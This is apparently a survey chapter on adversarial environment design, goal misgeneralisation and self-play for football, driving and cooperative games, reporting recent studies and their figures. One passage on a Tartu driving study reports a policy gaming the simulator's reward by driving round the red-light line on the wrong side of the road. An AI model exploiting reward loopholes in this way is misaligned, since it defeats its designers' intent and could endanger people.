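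| Test maze | PAIRED | Purely hostile designer | Random generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

In simpler test environments, such as four connected rooms, all three methods usually did well. PAIRED's advantage probably arose because its designer often built long corridors, which randomly placed blocks rarely form. Still, the PAIRED agents failed most of their attempts at both hard mazes, and five training runs are too few to measure the advantage precisely.

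### What the equilibrium guarantees

Dennis and colleagues prove that the learner has a minimax-regret policy if training reaches a Nash equilibrium in which the designer and the reference agent could not gain even by changing strategy together. For example, a new type of maze might increase regret only if the reference agent also learned to solve it.

Without this extra condition, any Nash equilibrium guarantees only that the learner does at least as well as the reference agent in every environment, so the learner may still perform poorly if the reference agent does.

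Training may not reach either kind of equilibrium, as with the cycling agents in earlier sections. The reference agent can also get stuck at a mediocre policy, which limits how complex the designer's mazes can usefully become. If a maze is solvable but both the learner and the reference agent fail it, its estimated regret is zero, the same as for an impossible maze, so the designer gets no reward for building it even if the learner's true regret there is large.

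The guarantee also covers only environments that the designer can build, so a guarantee of minimax regret over mazes does not extend to the inescapable chasm that trapped the XLand agent.

### Selecting and editing levels

Later methods replaced the trained designer with a search. Prioritised level replay (PLR) generates random environments (levels), estimates the learner's regret on each, and stores those with the highest estimates for further training. The robust version of PLR trains the learner only on stored levels. The more recent ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall, and keeps the edited levels with high estimated regret.

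These methods have no reference agent, so they estimate regret from the learner's own record. One common estimate is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max}-V(o_t)\big)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest score the learner has ever achieved on the level and $V(o_t)$ is the score its network predicts from observation $o_t$.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such estimates work. It introduced JaxNav, a simulation in which wheeled robots steer to a goal using distance sensors. On 2,500 levels, the estimate above rose slightly with the learner's success rate, although regret should fall as success rises. A second common estimate was so noisy that it ranked levels the robot had already mastered alongside useful ones. The methods therefore spent much of their training on levels from which the robot could learn little more. When four robots trained together,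 neither PLR nor ACCEL beat random generation.

The researchers propose a simpler score. If the learner solves a level with probability $p$, the level's learnability is $p(1-p)$, the same product that measured the learning signal from an opponent in the Elo model. This score is highest for levels that the learner solves half the time. By default, their method tests the learner on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It then draws half of the training levels from these and the other half at random.

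They then tested each policy on 10,000 random solvable levels, picked out those where it did worst, and ran it on them again, because some levels will have looked bad in the first run only by chance. With a single robot, all the methods had similar average success over the full set, but the learnability method did clearly better on the worst levels. It also beat PLR, ACCEL and random generation on the worst levels of a standard maze task.

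In tests with a single robot, a version that used the true failure rate and drew only solvable levels matched the learnability method. Rutherford and colleagues take this as evidence that the poor results come from bad estimates of regret and not from the theory. When the same version could also draw unsolvable levels, it favoured them and performed poorly, much like the purely hostile designer.

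This form of learnability applies only to deterministic tasks that end in clear success or failure. The worst-case test also draws its levels from the same random generator as training, so it can't reveal failures on kinds of levels that the generator rarely produces. Work on better estimates has continued, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

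### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent may fail in a new environment because it has lost its skill, or because it uses that skill to pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the cheese in a maze has nearly always been in the top-left corner during training. A mouse that has learned "go to the corner" looks just like one that has learned "go to the cheese". When the cheese is somewhere else, the first mouse still finds its way efficiently to the corner, so making it better at navigating would not help it reach the cheese.

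Abdel Sadek and colleagues show why ordinary training may not correct this. Suppose each maze is worth one point and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages at least 0.99 points, compared with 1 for a perfect mouse. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score could therefore produce either. In general, let scores lie between 0 and 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels where pursuing the wrong aim lowers the score. If training only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best average score and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, then at least one policy that pursues the wrong aim scores within that margin. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy.

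An adversary that maximises regret would instead choose only mazes with the cheese away from the corner, where the mouse's regret is 1 instead of an average of 0.01. The second theorem says that a policy $\pi$ within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum satisfies

$$V(\pi;\Lambda)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda)-\varepsilon$$

for every distribution $\Lambda$ of levels, where $V$ is the average score. The proof is short. If the agent can see the whole maze, some policy plays every maze perfectly and has no regret anywhere. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$, however the mazes are chosen. For an agent that sees only part of the maze, the guarantee is weaker because even the best policy may have some regret.

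The theorem assumes that the adversary can find the mazes that matter and that the reward is correct in them. The second assumption could easily fail, since a designer who overlooked a rare situation may also have written the wrong reward for it.

The researchers tested the theory on three tasks, training agents with random generation, robust PLR and ACCEL. They varied the share of levels that distinguish the right aim from the wrong one between 0.001% and 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The table shows roughly what share of these levels random generation needed for agents to learn the right aim.

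| Task | Wrong aim | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | go to the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | go to the dish, even without cheese | 1% |
| Keys and chests | collect more keys than there are chests to open | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly when measured against the wrong goal, so they were still competent. In the dish task, 1.5 billion training steps of random generation didn't fix the rarest cases as well as most of the regret-based methods did in 200 million.

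In the task with the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method learned the right aim when 1% of levels distinguished it from the wrong one. The best combination was ACCEL with exact regret, which the researchers calculated by solving each maze. It was robust in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 made that distinction.

One of the methods' two failures occurred when the generator produced no informative levels and the edits couldn't create any. The adversary then had none to select, so the agents learned the wrong aim. When the edits could move the cheese freely, ACCEL avoided the problem even without informative levels from the generator. This approach doesn't require anyone to know the wrong aim in advance, but the level editor must vary the right feature.

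Bad estimates of regret caused the other failure. In the keys task, ACCEL did worse than random generation when it used the learner's own best score to estimate the best achievable score. Ordinary levels had three keys and ten chests, while the informative ones had ten keys and three chests. High scores are hard to reach by luck when chests are scarce, so the learner's best score on the informative levels was probably far below what was possible, which made its regret there look small.

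In the two cheese tasks, however, regret estimated from the learner's record worked fairly well, which seems to conflict with Rutherford's results. One possible reason is that Abdel Sadek and colleagues subtracted the learner's measured average score, whereas Rutherford and colleagues tested an estimate based on the network's prediction. Abdel Sadek's agents also saw the whole maze, while Rutherford's robots saw only what was within sensor range.

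The format of an agent's inputs also affects robustness. In the dish task, the input included the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When each position appeared once, even agents trained on randomly generated environments became fairly robust. Agents therefore seem to learn the goal that is easier to read from their inputs, much as the Pong agents followed the opponent's paddle.

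### Choosing the opponent and the environment together

In a competitive game, the difficulty of an environment depends on the opponent. An open field may be hardest against an opponent that attacks head-on, while winding corridors may be hardest against one that defends. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three opponents and four environments. The numbers are the learner's regret.

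| Opponent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

Choosing the opponent and the environment separately, by average regret, gives opponent C in environment 3, with a regret of 0.4. Opponent A in environment 1 has the highest regret, 0.6, even though A's average is one of the lower ones among opponents and environment 1's is one of the lowest among environments.

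MAESTRO keeps frozen copies of the learner as opponents and stores a separate set of high-regret levels for each. It favours the opponents whose stored levels include the highest regret, but gives every opponent at least a small share of the games. Freezing the copies keeps the regret estimates meaningful, because a level's difficulty can change if the opponent keeps learning. With only one environment, the method becomes a version of AlphaStar's priority rule that uses regret instead of the chance of losing.

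The researchers tested MAESTRO on 13 laser tag levels and 21 racing tracks that it had not trained on. They compared it with six combinations of older methods, which chose levels at random or by PLR and opponents by self-play, fictitious self-play or AlphaStar's priority rule. MAESTRO did best overall in both games. On average across four laser tag levels and three tracks, it also beat specialists that had trained only on the test level or track for the same number of updates. This suggests that training in varied environments can prepare a policy for a particular environment better than training only in that environment.

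Samvelyan and colleagues prove that if training reaches equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game where both players see everything, the learner plays a Nash equilibrium in every environment the adversary still uses. They don't establish when training would reach equilibrium. The result doesn't apply directly to the two test games, which hide part of the environment from the players, but a weaker version covers such games. The opponents in the tests were other agents the researchers had trained for comparison, none of them specifically to beat a frozen MAESTRO agent.

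### Searching for blunders in simulated football

The same idea can expose failures in a policy that has finished training. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri et al., 2024) presents MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a trained team does badly. The paper applies it to TiZero, which was the strongest learned system for simulated 11-a-side football and had trained for 45 days using self-play and a hand-designed curriculum.

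MADRID repeatedly searches for situations that are bad for TiZero, where each situation is a starting position for the ball and the 20 outfield players. It divides the pitch into 160 areas and uses 51 reference teams, consisting of 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in programs. For each combination of ball area and reference team, it stores the worst situation found so far for TiZero.

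1. Pick a stored situation and move the players and the ball slightly at random.
2. Let the reference team play TiZero from there, and let TiZero play itself. Each game ends after a goal or 128 steps, compared with 3,000 steps in a full match.
3. Score a goal for the first team as 1 and a goal against it as −1. Subtract TiZero's result against itself from the reference team's result against TiZero.
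4. Average over four repetitions, and store the new situation if its regret is higher than that of the one already stored for its area and reference team.

This gives a lower bound on regret, since the best possible team might do better than the reference team. From random positions, the average was slightly below zero, as expected when TiZero is the stronger team. But in about 90% of the situations that MADRID found, a nominally weaker team outperformed TiZero. The reference teams scored against it about 70% of the time.

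Videos showed TiZero's players passing to teammates who were clearly offside, shooting from narrow angles and sometimes kicking the ball into their own goal. They always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an opponent moving slowly with the ball could walk past three defenders and score.

These failures are striking for a team that had seemed to master the game, but it isn't clear how often they would matter in a match. The search starts from randomly placed players, and an opponent might not be able to steer real play into such positions. The regret estimates are also noisy because each is an average over four games, so keeping the highest ones will overstate the regret in some situations. Rutherford and colleagues avoided this bias by running their policies again on the worst levels. Samvelyan and colleagues left retraining TiZero on the situations they found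 to future work, so MADRID has not yet repaired any of the failures it exposed.

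## Self-driving policies trained against copies of themselves

Researchers discovered TiZero's blunders when they started football games from unusual positions. A self-driving car faces similarly unfamiliar situations on any public road, because the other drivers took no part in its training. Unlike football opponents, drivers mostly share a goal, which is to avoid hitting each other. Self-play has still produced excellent drivers in simulation, but how well they cope with unfamiliar drivers seems to depend heavily on how varied the copies were in training.

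### One network for every road user

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) presents Gigaflow, a traffic simulator, and a driving policy trained in it. The simulator ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A single network controlled all of them, from pedestrians to large vehicles, and was trained with PPO on all their experience. In under ten days on eight GPUs, the simulated road users covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. Training used no human driving data and cost under $8,000, or less than $5 per million km.

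Copies of one network could easily all drive alike, so the researchers gave each road user its own reward. Reaching a destination or waypoint always earned 1 point, but the simulator drew the weights of most other terms at random at the start of each episode.

| Behaviour | Range of the penalty |
|---|---|
| Collision | 0 to 3, plus a tenth of the speed in metres per second |
| Leaving the road | 0 to 3 |
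| Crossing a stop line at a red light | 0 to 1 |
| Each breach of a comfort limit, such as hard braking | 0 to 0.1 |

A driver with a red-light weight of 1 loses as much by running the light as it gains from a waypoint. A driver with a weight of 0.05 loses almost nothing, so it learns to run red lights when it's in a hurry. The network receives the driver's own weights as an input, a technique called reward conditioning, and so learns a whole range of driving styles. If $w_j$ stands for the weights of driver $j$, each driver $i$ trains to increase

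$$\mathbb{E}_{w_1,\dots,w_N}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r^i_t(w_i)\right]\quad\text{with}\quad a^j_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid o^j_t, w_j)$$

The expectation is taken over every driver's weights, but driver $i$ sees only its own, so it has to be ready for a neighbour who ignores red lights or drives against the traffic. After training, the researchers can get a careful driver by setting the weights, without changing the network.

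They also made some drivers erratic. Up to 5% occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason. The network learned from the experience of the drivers around them, but not from their own.

Gigaflow's variety has limits. *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow moves pedestrians and cyclists with the same equations as cars and assigns their goals in the same way. *SHRED* trains the three groups together but gives each its own dynamics, rewards and goals. *TerraZero* (2026) makes a similar criticism and adds that Gigaflow's maps are all synthetic.

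### Benchmark scores and 17.5 years without an incident

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three sets of public benchmarks without further training. The table compares it with the best earlier system on each, where 100 is a perfect score.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
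| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

The earlier systems were specialists, each trained or designed by hand for its own benchmark, so it's impressive that one policy beat them all. It also did so among drivers it had never met. In nuPlan and Waymax, the scenes start from recordings of real traffic, but the other cars then follow versions of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). This formula sets a car's acceleration from its speed $v$ and its distance $s$ to the car ahead:

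$$\text{acceleration}=a-a\,(v/v_0)^4-a\,(d/s)^2$$

where $a$ is the maximum acceleration, $v_0$ the desired speed and $d$ a safe distance. The exponent 4 is the usual setting. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. The researchers reviewed them all and judged that it had caused and could have avoided only five. In the rest, either an IDM car did something that the policy couldn't avoid, such as swerving into it, or the scene began with a collision already under way, typically with a pedestrian.

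The scores need some qualification. Gigaflow's training maps were stretched and mirrored versions of CARLA's own maps, so the CARLA results are weak evidence of how well the policy drives on new roads. The researchers devised the overall Waymax score themselves. nuPlan is an easy benchmark. A rule-based planner that can't change lanes scores 92.1 on it.

The paper's best-known figure, an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving (over 3 million km) between incidents, comes from a different test. The researchers put 50 copies of the policy on each map and set them all to drive carefully. They removed the random noise in the vehicles' movements, had the policy make decisions more often than in training, and slightly overstated each vehicle's size to the copy driving it. For comparison, the paper gives human drivers' rates as one police-reported crash per 829,000 km in the United States and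 one crash of any kind per 24,800 km in San Francisco.

These numbers don't show that the policy is safer than a person, because every other driver in the test was a careful copy of it. Such a test also can't detect co-adaptation, which made the Paint Wars agents play badly against unfamiliar opponents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues present the result mainly as evidence that Gigaflow can simulate traffic reliably. They stress that all their work was in simulation, where the policy was given the positions and speeds of other road users directly. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has since extended self-play to policies that drive from camera images, and reports that their skill carries over to real-world observations.

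### Why driving has no equilibrium guarantee

The guarantee that protects an equilibrium policy from any opponent holds only in two-player zero-sum games. Driving is not one, and a simple example shows what can go wrong. Two cars meet on a narrow road, and each moves to its left or its right. Both score 1 if they choose the same side and pass safely, and 0 if they collide. If one car chooses left with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, each scores on average

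$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

If both drivers always keep left, neither gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Always keeping right is another. A policy that keeps left scores 1 with its copies and 0 with a driver that keeps right. Self-play can settle on either equilibrium, and a test among copies would give a perfect score both times. Tossing a coin gives the best guaranteed score, 0.5 with any partner, but it causes a crash half the time, even between two copies. Low exploitability is clearly the wrong goal here, because a good driver has to know which convention the others follow.

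*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes driving as a mixed-motive game in which drivers have their own destinations but need shared norms to reach them safely. A policy rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, which works as long as all the other drivers expect it. Gigaflow discourages such conventions with reward terms for lane position and direction, but someone has to think of each term and choose its range.

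### The same policy among other drivers

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, built a benchmark called BehaviorBench to test driving policies among different kinds of traffic. They chose 1,000 recorded scenes with a lot of interaction, such as merges, blocked lanes and turns across oncoming traffic. The policy under test drives one car. It scores zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise its score is

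$$0.2\,S_{\text{comfort}}+0.5\,S_{\text{alignment}}+0.3\,S_{\text{centring}}$$

where each $S$ lies between 0 and 1 and the last two measure how well the car keeps to its lane. The table multiplies the averages by 100.

The self-play policy in the table was trained using PPO and a fixed reward for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road, so it was never trained against Gigaflow's varied drivers. PDM is a rule-based planner, and the hybrid combines it with the self-play policy. The aggressive, normal and cautious drivers are three settings of one reward-conditioned network.

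| Other traffic | Self-play policy | PDM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 59.45 | 29.23 | 73.98 |
| IDM cars | 45.08 | 24.11 | 57.10 |
| SMART, a model that imitates human drivers | 47.23 | 30.44 | 62.90 |
| Aggressive drivers | 46.47 | 20.76 | 53.21 |
| Normal drivers | 42.57 | 14.02 | 46.98 |
| Cautious drivers | 40.14 | 8.42 | 39.10 |
| A mixture of the three | 42.57 | 12.69 | 44.88 |
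| Replayed human traffic | 37.07 | 20.68 | 52.37 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to the drivers they trained with, but the scores alone are weaker evidence for this than they look. The self-play policy scores 24% lower among IDM cars and 38% lower among replayed humans than among copies of itself. PDM was not trained with other drivers, yet its score falls by 18% and 29% with the same changes in traffic. The score of a planner that follows the IDM formula falls by 27% and 41%. Copies of the self-play policy may be easier to drive among. Replayed cars are especially difficult because they follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does.

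The collision figures are more consistent with overfitting. The self-play policy caused the fewest collisions among its copies and the most among replayed humans. The researchers also tested versions saved throughout a training run of 100 billion steps, and every version caused almost no collisions among copies. The collision rate among IDM cars was about ten times as high and did not improve steadily. A second reward, with added terms for comfort and lane-keeping, produced an even larger gap.

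It is not obvious how more self-play would close the gap. The other drivers are always copies of the policy, so its reward depends only on how well it drives among them. Once the copies almost never collide, further steps teach the policy little about collisions and nothing about drivers with different habits. Still, 100 billion steps is a tenth of Gigaflow's total, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that their policy mastered many difficult manoeuvres only between 100 billion and a trillion steps.

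Distelzweig and colleagues consider Gigaflow's varied rewards a highly effective solution to the problem, but they see two drawbacks. Gigaflow's training run was enormous, and someone still has to choose the ranges of the reward weights, which replaces one design problem with another. (Eugene Vinitsky is an author of both papers.)

A later experiment suggests that varied rewards help even without Gigaflow's scale. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward-conditioned policy for 100 billion steps using BehaviorBench's recipe. It scored 55.68 among replayed humans and 48.95 among IDM cars, while the fixed-reward policy scored 37.07 and 45.08. It averaged about 58 across the four kinds of traffic not driven by its own network, and about 59 in traffic driven by three settings of that network and by a mixture of them. Some of the improvement probably comes from training directly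 on comfort and lane position, which the benchmark also scores.

The hybrid planner from BehaviorBench is a cheaper remedy. It chooses each move as follows.

1. PDM proposes 15 ways of following the lane at different speeds and checks each against a four-second forecast, in which all the other vehicles keep their current velocity.
2. If any proposal is acceptable, the car follows the best one.
3. If they all fail, the planner takes the self-play policy's most probable actions, simulates each for one second and picks the best.

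In the hybrid, rules handle routine driving, and the learned policy takes over when the rules would leave the car stuck. The hybrid beat the self-play policy in every kind of traffic except among cautious drivers. On nuPlan it scored 92.5, compared with 67.2 for the self-play policy and 92.1 for PDM. But it works around the policy's failures without repairing them, and its score still drops by 29% when it drives among replayed humans instead of copies.

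### A reproduction in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Gigaflow's approach, aiming to eventually run a car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained two small networks on a detailed map of the city, with randomised reward weights. Both did far worse than Gigaflow on CARLA.

| | Gigaflow | Tartu, Deep Sets network | Tartu, transformer |
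|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 9,500 years | 630 years | 57 years |
| Parameters | 6 million | 596,000 | 638,000 |
| Training maps | variants of CARLA's maps | Tartu | Tartu |
| Score on the official test routes | 93 | 30 | 29 |
| Score on the LAV routes | 99 | 27 | 17 |
| Score on the Longest6 routes | 92 | 18 | 23 |

The Tartu policies had much less training than Gigaflow's and had never driven on CARLA's roads, so the comparison can't show that Gigaflow's method fails to replicate. Their low scores also make them look more dangerous than they were. The transformer collided with other vehicles and pedestrians about as often as Gigaflow, and lost most of its points for breaking traffic rules, some of which it had no reason to learn.

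The researchers did not penalise crossing a stop line, because they treated all such lines as signs to give way. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, the car had no one to give way to. In 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. CARLA defines running a red light more strictly than the training simulator does, and this difference accounted for about 84% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected.

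In the other 16%, the policy exploited a loophole in how the simulator modelled traffic lights. The simulator represented a light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and penalised a car for crossing it on red. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy learned to drive round it on the wrong side of the road. Sisask and colleagues suggest also penalising cars for driving through the junction on red. They could not explain why Gigaflow rarely ran red lights, although it seems to have modelled traffic lights in much the same way.

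The policies also relied too much on others giving way. Sometimes a car pulled out to pass another while a third came towards it. The two facing cars braked in time, but neither moved out of the way, so they stayed stuck. Two of the transformer's 15 collisions with vehicles happened because it did not give way at a four-way stop.

In a test on the Tartu map, copies of the policy followed a convention that people do not share. The researchers set up 63 encounters between two copies, one on a main road and one approaching from a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who gave way in only one encounter. The copies had a reliable way of deciding who went first that did not depend on the road markings. Human drivers on either road would expect the car on the side road to wait.

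The study also confirms that randomised weights produce different drivers. Late in training, 49% of collisions involved at least one driver with a collision weight below 0.1, although only 19% of randomly matched pairs would include one. However, raising the weight for leaving the road above a fairly low level made no difference to how often drivers left it, so a wide range of weights doesn't guarantee an equally wide range of behaviour.

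### Half an hour of human driving

One way to teach a policy human conventions is to show it some human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a network $\tau$ to imitate a small sample of recorded drivers, and then froze it. They trained the driving policy $\pi$ by self-play from scratch, with a penalty for departing from what $\tau$ would do:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o)\big)\right]$$

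Suppose the reference policy $\tau$ brakes with probability 0.9 and otherwise continues. The KL term is about 1.76 if $\pi$ brakes with probability 0.1, but only about 0.04 if $\pi$ brakes with probability 0.8. In poker, a similar pull towards a reference policy stopped self-play from cycling. In driving, it favours the conventions people use.

The task reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The researchers then tested the policies in 10,000 held-out scenes where all other road users replayed recorded human movements. The table gives the percentage of scenes with each kind of failure.

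| Human data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Adding thirty minutes of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, though cars left the road about twice as often. The best policy trained with human data also had milder crashes, with 2% of its at-fault collisions involving a speed change of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% for plain self-play. A network trained only to imitate people, using 52 days of recordings, caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes.

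Surprisingly little human data is enough, possibly because the data only has to settle which convention the policies follow. In the narrow-road example, keeping left and keeping right earn the same reward, so even a weak preference can decide between them. Self-play can then teach the policies to drive safely within that convention, over about 60 years of simulated experience. The policies did drive much better than the imitation networks that guided them.

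Policies trained directly against recorded human traffic did even better in that kind of traffic, with at-fault collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3% of scenes. But the rate rose to between 0.8 and 1.2% when copies of those policies drove together, because they too had specialised, to recorded traffic that never reacts.

The test used held-out recordings, but they came from the same dataset as the human training data, and the recorded cars couldn't respond to the policy. In the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8%, although the policies still outperformed the alternatives. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well these results would carry over to real roads.

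### Anchoring to a larger model

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much stronger reference model, trained on a large collection of recorded human trajectories. The reference model takes the whole scene as input, while the driving policy gets only what is near its own car. During self-play, a KL penalty discourages the policy from departing from the reference model, and a bonus can be added for actions to which the reference model assigns high probability. Most of the benefit came from the penalty. Used alone, the bonus made driving less varied, probably because people do many different things in the same situation and the bonus favours the most common one.

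The researchers measured how closely simulated traffic resembled held-out recordings, on a scale where higher is more realistic. Plain self-play scored 0.710, an earlier method with a simpler imitation network scored 0.716, and SPACeR scored 0.741. The best pure imitation model scored 0.766 but ran about ten times slower. SPACeR barely depended on the quality of its reference model, scoring 0.732 even with a small one that scored 0.636 itself.

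This test measured realism but not safety among unfamiliar drivers. Chang and colleagues show that the metric can also be misleading. It penalised a car for driving straight on because the recorded driver had turned into a car park, and it can reward cars for repeating collisions that appear in the recordings only because of sensor errors.

Chang and colleagues see the SPACeR policies mainly as traffic for testing other driving systems. In a trial, 38 planners drove among SPACeR cars, among cars driven by a large imitation model, and among replayed traffic. Their scores with SPACeR cars agreed less with their replay scores than their scores with the imitation model's cars did. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that SPACeR cars react more realistically. That may be right, but unrealistic traffic would also lower the agreement.

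### Retrying failures in another style

Some failures persist because further self-play keeps repeating them. Wei and colleagues found that after 100 billion steps, their reward-conditioned policy failed on BehaviorBench mostly by running out of time. It would wait for a gap in traffic and never go. Their method, CounterPlay, uses the network's existing range of driving styles.

1. Find a car that failed during self-play, and go back to an earlier moment.
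2. Replay the scene from there with five styles between cautious and aggressive, letting the other cars react.
3. Keep a retry only if the car reaches its goal and no other vehicle has a new or earlier accident as a result.
4. Run the best retry again with fresh random numbers to check that it didn't succeed by luck.
5. Train the policy in its normal style to imitate the successful retry.

The choice of moment matters, because a new style can't help if the car is already stuck. The network's value estimate predicts how well things will turn out from a given moment. If $V_{\max}$ is its highest value in a period before the failure and $V_f$ its value at the failure, the method goes back to the last stored moment when the estimate was at least

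$$V_{\max}-\rho\,(V_{\max}-V_f)$$

With $\rho=0.5$, this is the last moment before more than half of the value was lost.

Wei and colleagues ran this for one billion extra steps and, for comparison, continued self-play for the same number. The scores are for BehaviorBench's 1,000 interactive scenes.

| | Before | Continued self-play | CounterPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among IDM cars | 48.95 | 50.92 | 59.73 |
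| Among replayed humans | 55.68 | 53.53 | 63.51 |
| Average over all eight kinds of traffic | 58.53 | 58.69 | 66.61 |
| At-fault collisions | 3.75% | 2.17% | 2.57% |

CounterPlay resolved 46% of the timeouts, while continued self-play resolved 5%. CounterPlay also kept 95% of the earlier successes. The gains were largest in traffic from outside the policy's own network, which is good evidence that the repair generalises. However, all eight kinds of traffic were fixed, and none was trained to exploit the repaired policy.

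Much of the problem was excessive caution. Switching the original policy to its aggressive style raised its score to 69.85, higher than CounterPlay's score in the normal style, but also raised at-fault collisions to 4.38%. In the aggressive style, CounterPlay scored 73.60 with an at-fault collision rate of 1.92%. CounterPlay therefore taught the policy when to be assertive, which changing the style setting alone could not do.

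The researchers also adapted Cornelisse's human-data penalty to the same policy and budget. It raised the average by three points on randomly chosen scenes but had almost no effect on the interactive ones. This doesn't contradict the original result. Cornelisse and colleagues applied the penalty from the start of training and for 20 times as many steps, and conventions may be harder to change once a policy has learned them.

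### Traffic that trains to cause failures

CounterPlay learns from failures that arise in self-play. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) instead trains the surrounding traffic to cause them. Its method, ADV-0, treats driving as a zero-sum game between the car and an adversary that controls the traffic, and trains the two in turn. The paper reports that this produces effective dangerous scenes and helps both learned policies and conventional motion planners handle a range of rare risks. It also gives a theoretical analysis connecting the training objective to a lower bound on performance in rare real-world situations. The method needs a detailed simulator running throughout training and does not yet work from camera images.

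Making the game zero-sum restores the worst-case reasoning that doesn't apply to ordinary driving, but it assumes that other drivers want the car to fail. Real drivers rarely do, and an adversary free to do anything could ram the car, much as the hostile maze designers made mazes unsolvable by walling off the cheese. The training is useful only to the extent that the adversary sticks to manoeuvres that a person might make and the car could survive. Even then, it mainly teaches the car to survive bad driving. The car also needs to know what ordinary drivers expect of it, such as who goes first at a junction, and an opponent rewarded for causing crashes gets no reward for teaching it that.

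## Cooperative games, where an adversary can simply sabotage

In a fully cooperative game, unlike in driving, all the players receive the same reward. Self-play therefore no longer searches for weaknesses, because a player that exploits its partner's mistake lowers its own score. An adversary does search for them, but the easiest way for it to lower the score is to stop doing its part of the task.

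### Private conventions in a shared kitchen

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to show why human mistakes matter more in cooperation than in competition. In the competitive game, a program plans for its opponent's best reply and expects to score 3, but scores 7 because the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the program relies on its human partner to help reach an outcome worth 8, and when the partner makes a mistake, both score 1.

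Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* to study this problem. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns 20 points for both. The game's five kitchens require different kinds of coordination.

Agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with copies of themselves and much worse with a network that imitated people. Like the simulated cars in Tartu, they had settled on conventions that only their copies shared. In one kitchen they used only one of the two pots, and waited beside it while their partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen they usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

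Another agent trained with an imitation of human players as its partner. In a study with 60 people, it scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play (p = 0.01) or in a small population (p < 0.01). This analysis excluded games in which people made little attempt to cooperate, perhaps because those players wanted to see where the agent would fail. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

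### A varied pool of partners

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tried to get the same benefit without recording any people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, keeps old versions of agents, an idea borrowed from competitive training.

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, with different random starting weights, so that they can settle on different conventions.
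2. Save each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained, to represent different levels of skill.
3. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent to cooperate with them.

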